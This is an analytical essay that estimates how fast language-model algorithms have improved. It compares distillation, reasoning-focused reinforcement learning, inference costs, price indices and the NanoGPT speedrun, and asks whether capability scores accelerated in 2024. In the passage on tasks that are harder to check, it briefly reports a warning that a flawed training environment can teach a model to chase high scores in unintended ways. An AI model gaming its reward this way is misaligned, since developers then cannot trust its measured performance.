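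Leaving out the teacher's compute can greatly inflate the measured rate of progress. Suppose the first model to reach a certain test score takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and improvements other than distillation cut that requirement 2.8-fold a year. A year later, a model trained without a teacher would need 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If distillation saves another factor of ten, a student would need 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. An analyst who tracks the least compute needed to reach that score would report 28-fold progress in one year. If distillation still saves a factor of ten the year after, the measured rate drops back to 2.8-fold.

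Teacher models also improve, which can prolong the effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason the inference compute needed for a fixed quality has fallen about 3-fold a year. As the largest models get better, their small students reach levels that once required a larger model. This remains a hypothesis, but it shows how distillation could produce a steady trend as well as a jump.

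Distillation can change pretraining loss only if it happens during pretraining. Training on a teacher's answers after pretraining, as with Orca, leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. A student that learns from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining could reach a lower loss for its own compute, which would give the loss-based figure the same accounting problem. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding distilled models.

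### Changes of rate, one-time gains and changes in what is measured

Instruction tuning mainly changes what is worth measuring. It doesn't affect trends in pretraining loss, but it can cause a jump in capability scores when a dataset moves from base models to tuned ones. An analyst who compares GPT-3 with a later tuned model would count that jump as part of the rate of progress. Once every model being compared is tuned, instruction tuning can add to the trend only if it improves.

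Mixture-of-experts is closer to a one-time gain in efficiency, although its adoption can look like a change of rate. If the field took three years to move from dense models to a design that is seven times as efficient, the switch would multiply measured efficiency by about 1.9 a year during that period and then add little, because the gain grows only slowly with compute. If training compute rises 4.2-fold a year, the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted implies that the advantage over dense models grows by about 16% a year, doubling roughly every five years. This extrapolates well beyond the models they trained, but an effect of that size would not shorten an eight-month doubling time by much.

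Distillation gives a one-time saving to developers who can use an existing teacher, and it changes what analysts measure if they leave out the teacher's compute. It could also help small models catch up faster, but that would be little evidence about progress at the frontier, because a student needs a better model to learn from and can keep catching up only while someone trains better teachers.

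## Is reinforcement learning for reasoning a lasting speed-up or a one-time gain?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers people were likely to prefer. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The resulting reasoning models score much higher in mathematics and programming without any matching fall in pretraining loss. Developers made the switch to reasoning once, and then increased the compute for this training at a pace that could not last. Further gains depend mainly on whether they keep finding better methods and new problems to train on.

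### Learning from checkable answers

The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. At each step, a model with 8 billion parameters attempts each of 48 maths problems 16 times. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

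The size of the change depends on how the attempt's reward compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts.

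A model can learn to reason at length without being shown how. If its attempts succeed more often when it checks its work or tries a second approach, training makes those habits more common, and its answers get longer. They can grow so long that training becomes unstable, so Khatri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after about 12,000 tokens in most of their runs.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning gets little information from each token. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, even for a 12,000-token attempt, whereas pretraining gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token.

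### Inference compute as a second input

When researchers measure loss, the model predicts text someone else wrote. It spends the same compute on each token and can't think for longer. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to older models therefore uses only the number of parameters, the amount of data and the date.

A reasoning model's test score also depends on how much it writes before answering. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 5 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 500-token answer and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 15,000-token one. Its training compute and pretraining loss are the same, but its score on a hard maths test may differ greatly. The training "compute needed for a fixed performance" therefore depends on how much inference compute the model may use.

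In a discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant sees no reason to treat reasoning training differently from the transformer, which also spread through the field and which everyone counts as algorithmic progress. The participant also allows that inference compute may be replacing training compute, which would make it improper to compare models that use little inference compute with models that use a lot. These points can both be right. Reasoning training is a real improvement in method, but an estimate of progress that counts only training compute leaves out the inference compute these models use.

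### A tenfold gain with much longer answers

Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much extra pretraining would have given the same benefit as reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a test, as a function of pretraining compute. They then used the curve to find how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's likely predecessor.

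On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pretraining compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two sets of competition maths problems, several OpenAI models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning models they studied probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

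At the old doubling time of eight months, a tenfold gain would take about 27 months. This comparison is rough, because the doubling time applies to loss and the tenfold gain to test scores. Ho and Berg say the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's. That is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7- to 10-fold gain from the transformer, but not with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a several hundred-fold gain at large scale.

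The estimate relies on some guesses. OpenAI had not confirmed which models share a base, and there were few models to fit the curves to. Some test questions may have appeared in training data. The curves also don't account for other improvements in pretraining, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

Running the models also costs more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its "extended thinking" mode. Turning that mode on multiplies the number by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

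Whether this is a good trade depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10²⁵ FLOP. She could spend up to 20% more on reasoning training, after which the model writes 15,000 tokens per answer instead of 500. Or she could spend 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining a model 3.2 times as large, which still answers in 500 tokens. The reasoning model saves at least 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. Its total compute stays lower until it has given about 65 billion answers, or 650 for each of 100 million users.

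### GPT-4o and o3

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 above uses data from two companies. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, and Pachocki reports them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The capability scores come from Kaplan, who used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports both sets. Epoch AI's own scores, based on data from September 2026, differ somewhat.

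| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large on both Anthropic's index (22 points) and Epoch AI's (18 points), but their losses differ by only 0.002. That difference may not mean anything, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out text to test on.

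GPT-4.5 shows the reverse, with the lowest loss in the table but scores about 5 points below o1's on both indices. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 11 points above the original GPT-4, a gain that reflects two years of other improvements as well as the extra compute. o1 scored 14 points above GPT-4o. By this measure, Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate looks reasonable and perhaps a little low.

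The o1 comparison is cleaner than the o3 one. OpenAI keeps the relationships between its models secret, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers only a best guess at them. Ho and Berg think OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, which came out two days earlier and scored 137.5 on Epoch AI's index. If so, the step from GPT-4.1 to o3 added fewer than 10 points, and much of the 18-point gap came from improvements already in GPT-4.1.

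Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. 机器之心 reports the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic used a different test text, so its losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. The equal losses also support Ho and Berg's 2025 guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially the earlier model with reasoning training.

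Other pairs in Epoch AI's data differ by less. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, and the "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 points above the ordinary version released the same month. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was only one point ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, well within the uncertainty. These gaps may understate the gain from reasoning because some ordinary models had already benefited from it. DeepSeek, for example, partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1.

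### The case for a one-time gain

Developers initially spent very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with 100,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute by Khatri and colleagues' estimate. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning stage of R1's training, at a time when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. Developers could therefore multiply their spending on reinforcement learning without raising the total much. OpenAI increased that spending more than tenfold from o1 to o3, which it released four months apart, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

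Growth at that rate cannot last long. Starting from 3.75% of pretraining compute, reinforcement learning would match pretraining after a 27-fold increase, which is fewer than two tenfold steps. It would then use half the training budget, and giving it the other half would only double its compute. After that, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth in frontier training compute given earlier, the next tenfold increase would take about 19 months instead of four.

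In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord adds that each increase in reinforcement learning compute has improved performance fairly little. Using OpenAI's published results, he found that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. If that relationship holds throughout, multiplying training compute by any factor helps as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. The entire 27-fold catch-up would then help about as much as using five times as much inference compute. Ord concludes that further increases in such training will soon be impractical, and that most later gains will require models to generate far more tokens.

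On this view, reasoning models caused a level shift that looked like a slope change while developers were still scaling up.

### The case for a lasting speed-up

OpenAI interpreted the same growth more optimistically. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that reinforcement learning follows the same trend as pretraining did, with more compute giving better performance. Pretraining also had diminishing returns, but developers still scaled it up a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

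Better methods can also raise the level at which performance stops improving. Khatri and colleagues estimated that, with one common recipe, their model would level off at a 52% success rate on new problems. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised that limit to 61%, and changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also raised it considerably. But these gains overlap, as they did in the transformer experiments. Removing any one improvement from the finished recipe barely changed the limit, though it usually made training less efficient.

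Improvements that raise the score at which a method levels off do not fit the idea of a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method levels off at 52% and the new one reaches 55%, no amount of reinforcement learning compute would get the old method to 55%, so the gain has no finite value at that score.

A better pretrained model also makes reinforcement learning more effective. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Progress in pretraining could therefore keep adding to the gains from reasoning after the budgets level off.

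New training environments are the other source of growth. An environment is a set of tasks and a way to score them, and Anthropic now uses thousands, according to 机器之心. Each new kind of task gives the model something to learn after it has mastered the old ones. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which would make little sense if reinforcement learning had few gains left to offer.

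### What the scaling curves show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU hours measuring how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out of training, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches. C is reinforcement learning compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

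The largest experiment in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained a model for 100,000 GPU hours. A performance curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000 hours.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether the levelling-off matters in practice. It usually appears only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford, and a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits the data about as well. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise reports designing the training of its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to sustain such steady gains over many thousands of steps.

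Existing experiments can't easily distinguish between the two rules. In the following made-up example, the S-shaped curve starts at 20%, levels off at 60% and has B = 1. The straight line passes through the curve's first three points.

| Compute relative to C_mid | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 56% | 60% |
| 27 | 59% | 70% |
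| 81 | 60% | 80% |

Suppose researchers have data up to three times C_mid and then double the compute. The curve predicts 54% and the line predicts 56%. Khatri and colleagues found that repeating the same training run could change the estimated limit by about two points, so a two-point gap would be hard to detect. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that forecasts for maths are reliable only up to about twice the compute used in the fit, and that forecasts for coding and planning are less accurate.

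Khatri and colleagues produced these curves with a fixed model and a fixed set of 53,000 maths problems, and a success rate cannot exceed 100%. When the curves level off, they show that the model has learned most of what it can from those problems with that method. A better model with new problems might continue to improve.

But even the straight line supports part of the one-time argument. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the pace of improvement depends on how often compute doubles. Compute doubles about ten times a year if it grows tenfold every four months, but only about twice if it grows 4.2-fold a year. Gains from extra compute alone would therefore slow to about a fifth of their earlier pace after the catch-up. To make up the difference, developers would need better methods, new environments, stronger pretrained models or longer answers. The experiments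 compare methods over a short period, so they don't show how fast these other sources improve from year to year.

Capability scores have not yet shown the slowdown that the one-time view predicts. The leading scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, including earlier ones. But several things changed during those years, including OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell faster in 2026. Developers may also have scaled up reasoning at different times. In a late-2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that progress sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggests that both may reflect the same switch to large-scale reasoning training. If companies made one-time gains at different times, the industry's trend could stay steep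 for longer than any one company's gain lasted.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

Ho and Berg could partly separate the effect of training from that of thinking time because users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. Without it, about half the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain, for example, would be the product of about a 3.2-fold gain from training and a 3.2-fold gain from extended thinking. The training gain also involves more inference compute, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

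Some of the apparent improvement from training also depends on allowing longer answers. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better.

If developers had to lengthen answers indefinitely to keep improving their models, the models could become too expensive to use. METR's time horizon can be used to check this. It measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. Longer tasks normally require more tokens, so a rising cost per task is not a problem in itself. The cost has to be compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

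One proposal, from a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is to compare how quickly inference costs and time horizons double. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks for $6 each, while a person charges $60 an hour. If the model's time horizon doubles every four months, after a year it can complete eight-hour tasks, for which a person would charge $480. If its cost per task also doubles every four months, it rises to $48, still a tenth of the human price. If the cost doubles every three months instead, it rises to $96, a fifth of the human price, and the model would cost as much as a person after a little over three years.

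Redwood Research considered inference costs on METR's tasks and judges that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable inference scaling. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ord's result. Longer answers may still have contributed a lot, since a model's costs could rise a great deal and stay below a person's. To isolate improvement in the models themselves, researchers would have to give successive models the same inference budget for the same tasks.

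### Why gains concentrate where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning can only improve what the reward measures. A program can check a number or run a test in seconds, as often as training requires, but it can't easily judge whether a short story is moving. Longer reasoning also helps more when the model can detect its own mistakes, as it often can in a calculation.

The test results mostly fit this explanation. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models were far ahead on competition maths but barely ahead on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing. But reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which requires many original answers to open questions, and on VPCT, a visual test. Of all the tests for which Ho and Berg had pairs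 of models, only about 10% showed essentially no gain, and most showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points.

Those tests are not a fair sample of useful work, because test designers also prefer questions with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may therefore be less general than its main figures suggest. The same problem affects Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate, which comes from maths and science tests with definite answers. On a task that reasoning training doesn't help, there would be no equivalent gain.

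Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that are harder to check. Ho and Berg cite OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which the company developed ways to train on answers that a simple program cannot mark. Rewards for such answers are easier to get wrong, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in even one environment can teach a model to pursue a high score in unintended ways. If developers succeed, each new area could have its own period of rapid catch-up, and the overall pace could stay high even though the gain in any one area levels off.

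## How fast have algorithms improved since 2020?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in newer models range from less than 2× to 60× a year. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the analysts measured. Some estimates track the compute needed to train a model, and others track the price of using one. They also differ in whether they measure the resources a developer needs to match an existing level of performance or the contribution of better methods to the leading models reaching a new one.

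The estimates also come in different units, but they all convert to a yearly efficiency factor F, the number of times less compute or money the same performance takes after a year:

F = 2^(12/T), for a halving time of T months

F = e^g, for a rate of g log points a year

F = 1/(1 − q)⁴, for a fall of q per quarter

For example, 0.92 log points a year is 2.5×, and a fall of 47% per quarter is about 13×.

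### Training compute and the price of use

A developer pays once to train a model, but someone pays for computation every time the model answers. The price of an answer is roughly a product of three things:

price = (operations per answer) × (hardware cost per operation) × (markup)

Better chips lower the hardware cost, and competition lowers the markup. Better methods reduce the number of operations, but so does spending more on training, because a small model trained on extra data can match a larger one and costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

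Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute of last year's model, gets the same performance, and sells answers at a tenth of the price. A price index would record tenfold progress in a year, even though the company used no new method. Reasoning models can have the opposite effect, since they save training compute but use more operations per answer.

### About 3× a year, from open models

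Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove the effects of hardware and markup from the price. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They regressed the log of this cost on the model's score and the date, so the date term measures how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

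A separate fit for open-weight models was meant to limit the effect of markups. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open models and 5.3 for all models. On competition maths, the difference was much larger, with factors of 4.7 and 11.7.

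Dividing the open-model figures by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware gives 3.2× for science (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3× for maths (1.4 to 7.9). This divisor assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite describes a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar. That would make the divisor 1.3 and the science figure 3.5×.

The choice of models matters much more. These figures exclude any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. With all open models included, the maths figure drops to 1.9× and the science figure to 0.85× (0.4 to 1.7), which would mean that a fixed science score took slightly more computation each year. The restriction makes economic sense, because a sensible buyer would ignore a model that costs more and does worse, but it also steepens the trend by removing new models that failed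 to improve on old ones. The 3× therefore describes only the open models with the best performance for their price, and it comes from just 35 price observations for science and 30 for maths.

Gundlach and colleagues call what remains algorithmic progress, but they define it broadly enough to include better data and distillation.

### About 13× a year, from market prices

Epoch AI's figure is much higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games such as chess over three years. The cost fell by a factor of 13 a year on average, with factors of 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for maths. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond was 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

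The estimate of 13× a year is not adjusted for hardware or markups. Dividing by 1.43 for hardware would still leave about 9× a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the gap between 13× and 3×. Shrinking markups on closed models could explain more of it, as could the different tests and dates. A reader commenting on the article noted that companies may also be selling at a loss.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token fell by 9× to 900× a year, including 40× for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of running the whole test, since reasoning models generate many more tokens. Their data also covered far more models and started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

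Prices across the whole market fell more slowly than the best available price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell 2.1× a year (0.73 log points) over 2025 and 2026. When Zhu compared the prices of the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, the fall was only 1.1×. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell.

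Zhu also tested how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the rate by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. A stable ranking is not enough to measure the price of constant quality, because that also depends on how far apart the models are.

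### Catching up with an existing level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by 16× to 60× a year. This estimate avoids the problems with prices because it measures compute.

Many proprietary models are missing from this comparison because their training compute is unknown. Some levels therefore start from a model such as xAI's Grok 3, which used so much compute that almost any later model looks efficient beside it. But compute also fell steeply at levels that don't include such models, so these models can't explain the whole result.

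Matching a level of performance is easier than reaching it first. Later developers know it is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's answers without paying to train that model. These advantages could produce especially large savings soon after a level is first reached.

Prices follow this pattern. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score initially falls 75× a year, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that prices fell 31× a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

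The average catch-up rate therefore depends on how recently models first reached the levels being tracked. Benchmark designers replace tests once models approach full marks, so capability data tend to contain many levels that models reached only recently. But the texts Ho and colleagues used for the eight-month estimate stayed in use for years. This difference could make the newer rate look faster even if catch-up at every level followed the same path as before.

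Estimates from small samples are very noisy. Epoch AI notes that fitting a line to the few models at one level has occasionally given rates as high as 30,000× a year, which it treats as outliers.

### Reaching a new level

A company can measure progress at the frontier by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, then dividing by the compute that model actually used. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies measure their gains this way. In his made-up example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is 3.3×.

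If the new methods work better at larger scale, part of that gain comes from the bigger training run. With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 methods would have produced a weaker model, which the 2025 methods could have matched with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The two figures are fairly close because the company updates its baseline every year. In an estimate that uses LSTMs as the baseline for a decade, the effect of growing compute accumulates.

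Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about 4× a year. In the passage quoted by *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he defines a 2× gain as getting the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He starts from 1.68× a year, a figure his team published in 2020, and thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since. He adds that the old figure leaves out hardware and efficiency, so his 4× may include some of both.

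According to the post, this may involve double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. That is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but an analyst who multiplies it by the full growth in chips overstates the growth in effective compute.

The post's own estimate is far lower, probably less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. This covers improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. It excludes better data and methods for handling longer passages, which the post describes as important but hard to quantify. The post also notes that 4× a year for seven years would be a gain of more than 16,000-fold, although Amodei may have meant only the current pace.

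Anson Ho's best guess, in his article for Epoch AI, is that algorithms have become about 10× as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His figure covers all training, including post-training, which the statistical estimates capture poorly. Ho is unsure of it. At 10× a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he finds it hard to see how the modest differences in design between the two models could explain that. He suggests better data and gains that grow with scale as possible explanations, but isn't convinced that they are enough.

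The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues implies a rate between Amodei's and Ho's. According to Tadepalli, they attribute 0.30 units of yearly progress to software and 0.27 to training compute. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as it has at the frontier, software progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 4.2^(0.30/0.27), or about 4.9, each year. This conversion is rough because the compute behind their estimate may have grown at a different rate.

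None of these frontier figures is adjusted for growth in inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3× to 18× a year, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. When they held cost constant, the estimated rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models dropped by about half. A score of 50% would rise to about 79% after a year without a limit on cost, but to only 66% at constant cost. Holding cost constant made less difference for maths and programming, and none among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, though with so few models it is hard to separate the effect of rising costs from that of time.

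### Retraining a small GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, begun in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and a fixed set of web text. The model can have up to 124 million active parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text, a perplexity of about 27. Unlike the capability estimates, the contest doesn't measure gains from post-training or longer answers.

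In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record-setting run from the contest's documentation. The records reduced the compute needed roughly 30-fold from the starting point. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips made runs only about 1.1 times faster, perhaps because the software was already highly optimised when the contest began.

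The yearly rate depends on the starting year. The contest's baseline is a 2024 version of a 2019 design, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6× a year. Counting only from 2024 would give about 5.5× a year. The longer period is a better guide to progress in the field, because contestants could use improvements that other researchers had made since 2019. The 5.5× figure partly reflects how quickly contestants combined those existing improvements.

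For the same reason, a test for a structural break in the contest's records would be hard to interpret. The records begin in 2024, so they include no earlier rate for comparison, and a change of pace could reflect a change in how hard people were trying.

The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the record-setting changes are unlikely to scale to larger models, and Gundlach suspects that contestants tuned their methods too closely to this one task. But gains were only slightly larger for models with 124 million parameters than for those with 1.5 billion. A contest at one fixed model size also can't show gains that grow with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the early progress to such gains.

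Gundlach, who also led that study, compares the two results. He spreads the study's 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58× a year. That nearly matches the speedrun's 1.6×, but most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer. After the switch, from 2019 to 2023, the experiments give only a 2.85-fold gain, or 1.3× a year. If both sets of results were exactly right, progress would have accelerated to more than 2× a year between 2023 and 2026, when the remaining gain of about tenfold would have come. However, the experiments may have missed some improvements before 2023, and some of the speedrun's gains may be specific to that contest.

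Counting better data would raise the speedrun figure. The developer Andrej Karpathy used fewer than 10 billion tokens to train a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. GPT-2 probably used about 100 billion. Including this roughly tenfold saving gives 2.2× a year from 2019 to 2026. But OpenAI repeated a smaller dataset many times when training GPT-2, so much of the saving may come from using data better rather than from better text. Karpathy's text may also be especially suited to HellaSwag.

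### Which figures can be compared with the early rate?

The early rate of 2.8× a year describes the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed loss. It therefore cannot be compared with the price estimates, with the 60× figure, which holds capability fixed instead of loss, or with the guesses of Amodei and Ho, which combine several kinds of progress.

Tadepalli's average of 2.5× a year includes the early rate, so it isn't independent support for that rate. Half the weight is on the 3.2× from open-model prices. The rest is on the early rate, an older rate for image classifiers, and the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale.

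OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate that achieving the same improvement through compute alone would have required training compute to grow 2× to 5× a year. This estimate is based on a single pair of models, and gpt-oss-20b also benefits from reasoning training and longer answers.

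| Estimate | Period | Held fixed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' early rate | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.8× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | Training compute | 1.6× |
| NanoGPT speedrun, from Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Loss, model size and data | 1.6× |
| Speedrun gain plus better use of data, from Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Loss for methods, HellaSwag score for data | 2.2× |
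| GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, from Epoch AI | 2020–2025 | Training compute | 2× to 5× |

The speedrun provides the only new figure at a fixed loss, and it is lower than the early rate of 2.8×. But the early rate includes the effects of better data and larger training runs, which the speedrun excludes. Adding data closes much of the gap, and 1.6× and 2.2× both fall within the early estimate's 90% interval of about 1.5× to 64×. The evidence at a fixed loss therefore shows no speed-up since 2020, but it comes from small models and could easily miss a speed-up that appeared only in the largest training runs.

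## Did capability scores begin rising faster in 2024?

Capability scores, unlike the evidence at a fixed loss, show a speed-up. On the two best-known measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, the leading models have improved about twice as fast since some point in 2024 as before. Both measures rely on a statistical model, and several doubts about the break come from how those statistical models work.

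### Putting different tests on one scale

A single test is useful for only a few years, because the weakest models score near 0% and later ones near 100%. The ECI links many tests into one longer scale, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates every C, D and a together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

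Take two invented benchmarks, both with a = 0.2.

| Capability | Easier benchmark (D = 140) | Harder benchmark (D = 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

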